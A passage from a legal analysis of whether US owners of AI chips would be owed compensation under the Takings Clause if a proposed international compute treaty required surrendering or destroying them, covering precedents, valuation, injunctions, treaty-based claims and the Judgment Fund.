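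The weakness of this defence is that the danger would be less imminent than in *Caltex*. The Court limited that ruling to its circumstances, in which enemy troops were about to capture the terminals. Owners under the MIRI draft would have 120 days to move their chips, and the coalition would let most of the chips keep running existing AI models. A government with time to negotiate a treaty, obtain the Senate's consent and prepare facilities also has time to arrange payment. The government would find it especially hard to invoke *Caltex* for chips that it kept and used, since it had paid for the supplies that the Army used in Manila.

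The defence would be much stronger in an actual emergency. If engineers lost control of an AI system and soldiers destroyed the data centre running it that night, a court might well treat the servers like the oil terminals. But that would not mean the government could collect every other covered cluster in the country without payment.

### Dangerous and outlawed goods

The defence most likely to trouble chip owners is that a legislature can ban harmful things without compensating their owners. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, when making beer was legal, but it lost most of its value after the state adopted prohibition. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a ban on using property in ways that injure public health, morals or safety "cannot, in any just sense, be deemed a taking". Mugler kept his buildings and could still use them for any lawful purpose.

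*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) goes further, because the state had property destroyed. Red cedars in Virginia carried a fungus that didn't harm them but ruined nearby apple trees, which were far more important to the state's economy. Under a state law, an official ordered landowners to cut down their cedars. The Supreme Court upheld the order even though the owners received nothing for the living trees. A government lawyer could say that AI chips, like the cedars, are harmless in themselves but endanger something more valuable.

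The comparison is imperfect because the cedars were already spreading disease to particular orchards, while most AI chips have harmed nobody. The cedars' owners could also use or sell the timber, whereas the MIRI draft would usually forbid chip owners even to salvage parts. It is difficult to call the chips a nuisance when the draft would allow the same chips to keep operating under supervision and would exempt smaller sets. In *Mugler*, the Court distinguished abating a nuisance from taking "unoffending property" from an innocent owner.

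However, courts can deny compensation even to an innocent owner. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors seized prescription drugs as evidence in a case against a pharmacy. The drugs belonged to a wholesaler that was not accused of wrongdoing, and they expired before the government returned them. The Federal Circuit refused compensation because the government had acted under its police power, the power to protect public health and safety. A chip owner would have to argue that seizing evidence for one trial is different from collecting an industry's equipment under a treaty.

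The federal ban on bump stocks is the closest modern test. These devices let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, and a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in October 2017. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded by classifying bump stocks as machine guns, which federal law already prohibited. Owners had to destroy their bump stocks or hand them over, as Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021) describes, and the government paid the owners nothing.

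A trial judge dismissed the owners' claims in 2019 because the rule protected public safety. The takings blog Inverse Condemnation objected that the court had not addressed the *Armstrong* principle that a few people should not bear burdens that in fairness belong to the whole public. The blog argued that even if banning the devices after the shooting made sense, that did not explain why an individual owner should bear the loss.

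In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that the machine-gun statute had always limited the owners' title, so they never had a right to keep devices that a valid reading of the statute prohibited. The owners replied that ATF had issued ten letters between 2008 and 2017 clearing devices of this kind. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2021), Judge Richard Taranto answered that the agency remained free to correct a mistaken classification. Judge Evan Wallach agreed only with the result. He would have relied on the police power because he worried that the majority's approach might give dangerous weapons the protection normally given to land.

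The majority's reasoning assumed that ATF had read the statute correctly. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that ATF had misread it, because a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machine gun. In June 2026, the Court of Federal Claims recounted that the owners' case had seemed over until that decision. In *Lane v. United States*, a proposed class action in the Northern District of Texas, the plaintiffs make the same takings claim and also claim that the government exacted the property illegally.

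Even before *Cargill*, *McCutchen* gave the government little support for seizing chips without compensation. Bump-stock owners had bought their devices under a specific ban on machine guns, whereas today's chip owners bought lawful equipment with no comparable limit on their title. Wallach's police-power approach would help the government more because it does not require a statute that predates the purchase. But he wrote only for himself, and a broad version of his rule would leave *Horne* with little effect, because officials can describe most seizures as protecting the public.

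Congress could strengthen the government's position by passing a statute early, providing that anyone who buys an AI chip after a certain date takes it subject to recall without payment under a future treaty. Because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, this condition would soon cover most of the hardware in use. The Supreme Court might still require payment. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), it held that a state cannot avoid the Takings Clause by redefining a traditional property interest, and a law that made every chip returnable on demand without payment would be open to the same objection.

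An unlawful order to surrender chips might still be a taking. The government is normally liable only for authorised acts, but in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024) the Federal Circuit let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic eviction ban that a federal agency had no power to issue. A company that obeyed an invalid presidential order could cite that decision.

### Bans that leave the owner in possession

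Instead of requiring surrender, a treaty could let owners keep their chips but forbid them to sell the hardware or run certain programs on it. The main precedent for doing this without payment is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which partly concerned the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which the Court had upheld in *Holland*. Federal rules banned the sale of objects containing feathers from protected birds, even if the feathers were older than the ban. Traders in Native American artifacts argued that the rules were a taking of their stock.

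The Supreme Court rejected the claim. The traders could not sell the artifacts, but they could still possess them, give them away, leave them to their heirs and perhaps charge people to see them. The government had not compelled anyone to surrender anything, and the loss of one right among many was not a taking. Sotomayor relied on *Allard* in her *Horne* dissent, finding it odd that the government could ban a sale without paying, while a programme that left growers some hope of profit was a taking. The majority answered that the means the government uses matter under the Constitution, as well as the economic result, and that the Hornes had to give up the raisins themselves.

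For chips, *Allard* would defeat most claims about resale limits, and probably claims about a ban on large training runs if the owner could still do other profitable work. It would not cover surrender or supervised destruction, and it would help the government less with chips that had to stay switched off. An artifact dealer could still earn money by displaying an old headdress, which is not a realistic use for an idle server. Under the draft, the owner also could not sell the chips without permission or break them up for parts, and so would keep title but very little else.

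### Destruction by international inspectors

The Takings Clause binds the United States, not other countries or treaty organisations. If an international inspector ordered a company to destroy its chips, the US government might therefore argue that it had taken nothing.

Two Federal Circuit decisions support that argument. In *Langenegger v. United States* (1985), El Salvador seized a coffee plantation in a land reform that the United States had encouraged. The court held that the United States would be responsible only if its own involvement was direct and substantial. In a 1987 case, owners of land on Lake Superior blamed a joint US–Canadian commission for high water that eroded their property. They could not recover from the United States because the commission was an international body, not an American agency.

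American involvement would usually be much greater under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which would have each government locate and consolidate the chips in its own territory, with foreign inspectors accompanying domestic officials. If federal marshals made a company deliver its servers to a building where inspectors crushed them, the marshals' part alone would probably make it an American taking. The government also could not avoid responsibility by letting someone else do the physical work. The intruders in *Loretto* and *Cedar Point* were a cable company and union organisers, but the Supreme Court required payment because state law had forced the owners to let them in.

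Remote shutdown is a closer question. Article VII of the draft would permit devices that let the coalition's Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Even if the command came from abroad, with no American official near the data centre, owners could reasonably argue that the United States had direct and substantial involvement, because American law would have made them accept the device and the United States would have a seat and a veto on the Council. Their claim would be much weaker if another country sabotaged or bombed a data centre under Article XII without American help.

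Congress addressed a similar problem in the chemical weapons statute of 1998, which lets owners sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for a taking caused by the convention's international inspectors or by American officials. Owners must give the government a year's notice before filing. A chip statute could copy that provision and extend it to remote commands, so that owners would not have to prove which government or organisation had switched off their machines.

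## How much owners would be paid, and whether a court could stop the surrender

Companies buy and sell used servers, so the fair market value of surrendered chips would usually be easy to establish. A compute treaty makes this harder because news of it could change the price of AI chips months before officials collected any.

Many owners would rather keep their hardware than be paid for it, but courts seldom block a taking that the law authorises if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. To stop a surrender, owners would generally have to show that the government had no authority for it or that they had no reliable way of getting paid.

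### Price changes before the taking

In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court described market value as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. The payment should leave owners as well off financially as if the government had taken nothing. But owners get nothing extra if the property suits their own business unusually well or if the government needs it badly.

*Miller* arose from a federal dam project in California that would flood a railway line. Congress gave the project final authorisation in August 1937, after surveyors had staked out possible routes for new track. A settlement called Boomtown grew up in the area, and in December 1938 the government took strips of land there for the railway. The Court held that the jury should ignore any rise in value after August 1937 that came from the likelihood of the taking. Otherwise, owners and buyers could profit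 by speculating on what the government would have to pay.

In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to movable property. Cors bought an old tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. In October the government requisitioned the tug and offered him $9,000. A lower court valued it at $15,500, of which $5,000 came from heavy wartime harbour traffic and the government's own need for vessels.

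The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the government did not have to pay the part of the price that its own demand had created, which Justice Douglas called "a hold-up value, not a fair market value". Cors could still be paid for any increase that came from his repairs or a general rise in prices. The Court reversed the award because the lower court had not worked out how much of the increase came from each cause.

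Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, doubted that anyone could separate the price increase caused by the government's demand from the increase caused by private demand. He reasoned that once the government had taken some tugs, harbour operators needed the remaining ones more and would have paid the higher price even if the government took no more. He did not want to send the lower court into "so murky a sea of speculation" to work out the difference.

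A compute treaty could raise prices in a similar way if it restricted the production of new chips but let existing ones keep running. The first surrenders would make the remaining chips scarcer and raise their price. Under *Cors*, the government could deduct that increase from what it paid for the rest, although owners would adapt Frankfurter's argument and say that AI companies really did need the hardware.

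Under *Miller*, owners whose chips came under the treaty later would be treated more generously. The Court said that when the government enlarges a project and then decides to take more land, the owners of that land keep the value it gained in the meantime, unless the land was probably part of the project from the start. Suppose a treaty covered clusters above 16 H100s, and the price of smaller sets rose because people could still use them freely. If the threshold later dropped to eight, the owner of ten H100s would have a good argument for being paid the higher price, unless the original treaty had made the change likely.

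Prices might well fall instead, since few people would pay full price for chips they expected to lose. *Miller* and *Cors* both concerned increases, but the U.S. Supreme Court treated decreases the same way in *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1970 case about land for a reservoir. It reasoned that compensation would not be just if the project itself could raise or lower it. In 1961, the Court had already told courts setting compensation to ignore any loss in value caused by an expected taking once the government was committed to the project.

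Owners and the government would disagree about when that commitment began. In *Miller*, the Court dated it from the final authorisation in August 1937, even though the President had approved construction in 1935 and Congress had already appropriated money. By analogy, a court might date the commitment from the Senate's consent to the treaty or the passage of a statute, rather than from the start of negotiations. An owner could then lose money if rumours of a deal depressed prices before either vote.

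The government could also argue that it owes owners only what their chips were worth after a training ban, and the landowners' cases do not resolve that argument. A compute treaty would probably restrict training as well as require surrender, and the government may not have to pay for a valid limit on how owners use their chips. If the ban lowered the price of chips, owners would have less valuable property by the time of the taking. Courts usually value land subject to existing zoning rules, but they disregard rules that a government adopted to make a later purchase cheaper. Chip owners would argue that the ban and the surrender were parts of one programme, which would be easy to show if both were in the same treaty.

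### A hypothetical order for 10,000 H100s

Suppose the government takes 10,000 H100s from one company. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At that price, the company's chips are worth $312.5 million. Suppose the market price then drops by half, to $15,625, after the treaty is announced. The company's compensation would depend on why the price fell.

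| Hypothetical situation | Value per chip | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The price does not change | $31,250 | $312.5 million |
| The price halves because buyers expect the surrender | $31,250 | $312.5 million |
| The price halves because better chips come out | $15,625 | $156.25 million |
| The price halves, with better chips causing one fifth of the fall | $28,125 | $281.25 million |
| The price halves because of a training ban that a court treats as separate from the surrender | $15,625 | $156.25 million |

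The dispute could therefore be worth more than $150 million to a single company. Economists for the two sides would compare the prices of AI chips with those of similar hardware outside the treaty, or look at how prices moved on days with important news. Neither method would be precise if a new generation of chips went on sale while governments were still negotiating.

The 2025 price is only an example. A court would want the price on the date of the taking for chips of the same age and condition, and AI chips lose value as faster ones replace them. If the government took complete servers, their processors, memory and networking equipment would add to the total.

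AI chips might have no market price by the time owners had to surrender them, because the MIRI draft would require approval for every transfer and ordinary sales could stop. In *Miller*, the Supreme Court accepted that courts must use other evidence when property has no market. For chips, they could use earlier sales, replacement cost or the rents customers had paid for computing time.

### Losses outside the market price

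A company that lost its chips would also lose the business it ran on them, but the government would usually not have to pay for that. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court said that when the government takes property outright, courts generally do not count the owner's lost profits, lost goodwill or moving costs. A private seller might demand extra for these losses, but the Takings Clause requires payment for the property, not for all the harm its loss causes.

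The rule is less harsh on a cloud company than it might seem, because the market price of servers already includes the ordinary income buyers expect them to earn. The price excludes any extra income a particular owner could have earned because of its customers, staff or software. An AI company that expected its next model to be worth billions would therefore receive the same price per chip as a company running old models for office workers.

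In *General Motors*, the government took part of a warehouse for about a year, forcing the company to clear out its stock and dismantle its fittings. The Court let the company use its removal costs as evidence of what a tenant in that position would charge to move out temporarily. An owner who had to relocate servers temporarily could argue for the same treatment.

The surrender could also leave an owner with an expensive empty building. Under *Miller*, when the government takes part of a single piece of land, it must also pay the owner for damage to the rest, but not for harm to the owner's separate property. A company might argue that the chips, cooling system and power supply formed one working unit. The government would answer that chips are movable goods and that the building could house other computers. The cases on land do not settle this question.

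Customers would be in a weaker position than owners. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A start-up that had reserved a year of computing time at a low price would probably have no claim against the United States if officials took the cloud provider's chips.

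Congress can pay more than the Constitution requires. It could cover removal costs or set a fixed price per chip model, which would spare most owners a lawsuit. Owners could still sue if that price fell below just compensation.

### Why courts seldom stop an authorised taking

The Tucker Act of 1887, now in *Title 28* of the U.S. Code, lets people sue the United States for money in the Court of Federal Claims when their claim rests on the Constitution. A judge hears the case without a jury, and owners normally have six years to file. Federal district courts can also hear claims of up to $10,000, but a covered cluster would be worth far more.

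Courts refuse to block takings mainly because owners can seek payment this way. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the pesticide case that Chief Justice Roberts distinguished in *Horne*, a trial judge had stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using and disclosing some of Monsanto's data. The Supreme Court agreed that the agency might be taking property, because for several years the law had guaranteed that such data would stay confidential. But it held that the judge should not have stopped the agency, because the Takings Clause does not require payment in advance and Monsanto could seek its money later under the Tucker Act.

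*Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) made it easier for owners to sue local governments but kept this limit. A Pennsylvania township had ordered landowners to open any cemetery on their property to the public during the day, and officials found old gravestones on Rose Mary Knick's farmland. Earlier precedent required owners to seek compensation in state court first. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent, five to four, holding that an owner has a constitutional claim as soon as a government takes property without paying. Roberts added that the ruling would not lead federal courts to strike down government programmes, because they should not block a taking if the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation.

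If Congress passed a valid statute requiring surrender, a company would therefore have little chance of keeping its chips by offering to prove in court that they were worth $312.5 million. The same would probably be true under a valid self-executing treaty. The company would have to deliver the hardware and then sue for compensation. Courts add interest for the delay, but that would not help a small firm that ran out of cash before the case ended.

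Congress could reduce that problem by adapting the law on taking land. The 1931 statute that the government used in *Miller* let it take title at once by depositing its estimate of the compensation with the court, and owners could draw on the money while they argued for more. Three of the *Miller* owners had shared a deposit of $2,550. The jury awarded them less, and the Supreme Court held that they had to repay the difference. Under a similar rule for chips, owners would receive money at about the time they handed over the hardware, but they might have to return some of it.

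### Seizures without legal authority

Courts can stop officials from taking property without legal authority, as they did for the steel companies in *Youngstown*. The government argued that the companies should wait and seek compensation, but Justice Black answered that earlier decisions made it doubtful whether owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure.

The doubt came from how courts read the Tucker Act. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court held that owners could not use the Act to recover for taken or destroyed property if their claim was really for a tort (a wrongful act) and the government had made no express or implied promise to pay. Seizing property without authority looks more like a tort than a taking the government has promised to pay for. The Federal Circuit's 2024 *Darby* decision gives owners a better chance of compensation, but a President could hardly rely on it to defend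 an unlawful order. If possible compensation were enough to make a seizure lawful, the government could take anything it was willing to pay for, even without legal authority.

Whether a court would block an order to surrender chips would depend heavily on the order's legal basis. If the President relied on a treaty that is not self-executing and had no statute to support the order, a court would probably issue an injunction. If he relied on a self-executing treaty or an implementing statute, owners would mostly have to accept compensation instead of an injunction, unless the order went beyond the text of the treaty or statute or violated some other right.

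Courts may read a vague law narrowly because the government must compensate owners for any taking the law authorises. In the early 1990s the Federal Communications Commission ordered local telephone companies to let competitors install equipment in their buildings. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in 1994 because the agency's statute did not clearly authorise it to make the companies give up that space. The judges worried that a broad reading would make the Treasury liable for a class of claims that Congress had never agreed to fund. A President who claimed that an old export or emergency law allowed him to collect chips would face the same objection, with far more money involved.

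Even owners with a strong case might need a quick ruling, because officials could destroy the chips during the lawsuit. To get a preliminary injunction, which preserves the situation until judgment, owners would have to show that they would probably win and that money could not repair the harm. Courts also weigh the public interest, which the Supreme Court relied on in 2008 to lift restrictions on naval sonar training. Government lawyers would argue that chips are replaceable and that letting them run is dangerous. Owners could reply that the treaty would bar them from buying replacements.

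An injunction might also protect only the owners who asked for it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot give relief to people who are not parties to the case. A large cloud company that sued could therefore keep its chips while a university that didn't sue had to surrender its servers. Owners could try to avoid this by bringing a class action.

Owners would also have trouble suing for both an injunction and money. Section 1500 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the owner has a suit on the same claim pending in another court. The Supreme Court decided in 2011 that this covers suits based on substantially the same facts, even if they ask for different remedies. An owner who lost a bid for an injunction in district court might have to finish that case, including any appeal, before suing for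 compensation, while the six-year limit kept running. Lower courts have generally applied the bar only when the other suit was filed first, so careful lawyers would file the compensation claim before seeking the injunction.

### Claims that depend on a treaty

Section 1502 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing claims "growing out of or dependent upon any treaty." If courts read it broadly, it would cover most lawsuits over a surrender under a compute treaty.

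Courts refuse injunctions because owners can get money from the Court of Federal Claims. If the government successfully argued that section 1502 closes that court to them, owners could then ask a district judge to stop the surrender.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Dames & Moore*. It did not decide whether suspending the company's lawsuit was a taking, but it considered whether the company could sue for compensation if it was. There had to be "reasonable, certain and adequate provision for obtaining compensation" at the time of a taking. The government conceded at oral argument that section 1502 would not bar the claim, and the Court agreed.

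The Court gave almost no explanation, but it cited *United States v. Weld* (1888), which had limited an earlier version of the rule to rights that a treaty itself creates. The same reading would protect chip owners under *S.N.T. Fratelli Gondrand*.

*Weld* involved a treaty, and its reasoning does not depend on how the United States made the agreement. That would weaken any attempt by government lawyers to distinguish *Dames & Moore* on the ground that the Iranian settlement was an executive agreement, not an Article II treaty. Another company with a grievance about the settlement did reach the U.S. Claims Court, which Congress had set up to hear such claims. In *E-Systems, Inc. v. United States* (1983), the company sought compensation for its liens on two Iranian aircraft.

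Congress's power to close this route goes beyond section 1502. After the United States tested nuclear weapons at Bikini and Enewetak in the Marshall Islands, islanders sued under the Tucker Act for the taking of their land. Some of their claims survived the government's first attempts to have them dismissed, as the U.S. Claims Court recounts in *Juda v. United States*. An agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands, approved by Congress, then ended the lawsuits and set up a $150 million fund and a separate claims tribunal.

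The Claims Court dismissed the cases in 1987, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissals the next year, reasoning that it was too early to assume the new system would pay too little. When the islanders asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Justice Department defended the dismissals, and the Court declined. The tribunal later awarded far more than the fund could pay.

A compute treaty might likewise send American owners to a special claims body with a fixed budget. The precedent is weaker for American owners because the islanders' own government had agreed to settle the islanders' claims. But it shows that courts may let Congress replace the Tucker Act, and may then wait to see whether the replacement works. Officials could destroy the chips while the courts wait.

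### The 1998 claims provision

A clause modeled on section 103 of the chemical weapons statute, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, would avoid the dispute over section 1502. Section 103 lets owners bring takings claims in the Court of Federal Claims and bars the government from claiming sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent.

The same section treats anything done under the convention as serving a public purpose. Similar wording in a chip statute would discourage owners from seeking an injunction on the ground that destroying their hardware was not a public use, but courts would still make the final decision about what the Constitution means.

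Owners must give a year's notice before filing a large claim. During that year, the State Department has to seek redress through diplomacy and other means, and the time does not count towards the deadline for suing. This suits a company whose secrets a foreign inspector has leaked, but it would suit chip owners less well, because they would already know who had their property and would only be waiting to ask for the money. Congress could drop the notice period for surrendered chips and keep it for disputes about inspectors.

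Other parts of section 103 would be useful with little change. If a company makes an initial showing that inspectors disclosed its confidential information, the government has to disprove the claim. AI companies would want this protection because an inspector checking how they use their chips might see valuable software or model files. Under the statute, the government also seeks to recover its costs from those responsible, and foreign inspectors whose actions made the United States liable face sanctions of at least ten years. These penalties could discourage leaks, but they might also make experts reluctant to become inspectors.

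A neighbouring section stops the government from making people give up constitutional rights connected with the convention in return for a federal contract or benefit. Many large owners of AI chips sell services to the government, and without this rule officials might ask them to waive compensation to keep that business.

### Whether the Judgment Fund could pay

Paying owners who won in court would require an appropriation, which Congress made in advance in 1956 by creating the Judgment Fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Judgment Fund*, Congress wanted to avoid having to approve a separate payment for each successful claim.

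Under section 1304 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, "[n]ecessary amounts are appropriated" to pay final judgments if no other provision exists for payment, the Treasury certifies the payment and the judgment is of a listed type. The list includes judgments of the Court of Federal Claims, which another section of the Code requires the government to pay from a general appropriation. The section 1304 appropriation could therefore compensate chip owners without a new vote in Congress, even if a treaty alone had ordered the surrender.

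The Judgment Fund has no fixed ceiling. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund* (2026) puts total payments at about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025, including $14.2 billion in 2020. The hypothetical $312.5 million award would be large but not unusual. A national surrender could require unusually large payments, because $60 billion would cover only 1.92 million H100s at $31,250 each.

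The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Judgment Fund cannot pay if another source of money is legally available. So if Congress set aside $5 billion for chip compensation and owners won $8 billion, the agency might have to ask Congress for the rest rather than draw on the fund. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that agencies generally must return to Congress when their own appropriation runs short. The implementing statute should specify that the Judgment Fund covers any shortfall.

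The fund also pays to settle lawsuits, but only actual or imminent ones. A President might try to use it to buy chips from willing owners by describing the purchases as settlements. In 2026, the Trump administration similarly used the fund for offshore wind buyouts, including about $928 million for TotalEnergies. Taxpayers for Common Sense questions whether those payments qualified, since nobody had filed a lawsuit.

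Congress became more suspicious of the fund that spring. The administration planned to draw $1.776 billion from it to compensate people who said the government had persecuted them, and more than 20 Republican senators raised concerns at one meeting, according to The Spokesman-Review's *What Congress can and can’t do to rein in Trump’s $1.8 billion*. The Associated Press's *Judge extends block on Trump’s $1.8 billion anti-weaponization fund* (2026) reports that in June a judge extended an order blocking the plan, even though the acting Attorney General had told Congress that the government was abandoning it.

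Congress removed a $100,000 limit on payments in 1977 and could bring one back. If it restored a limit without providing other money for chip owners, they could ask a judge to stop the surrender, arguing that they no longer had an assured way to obtain compensation.
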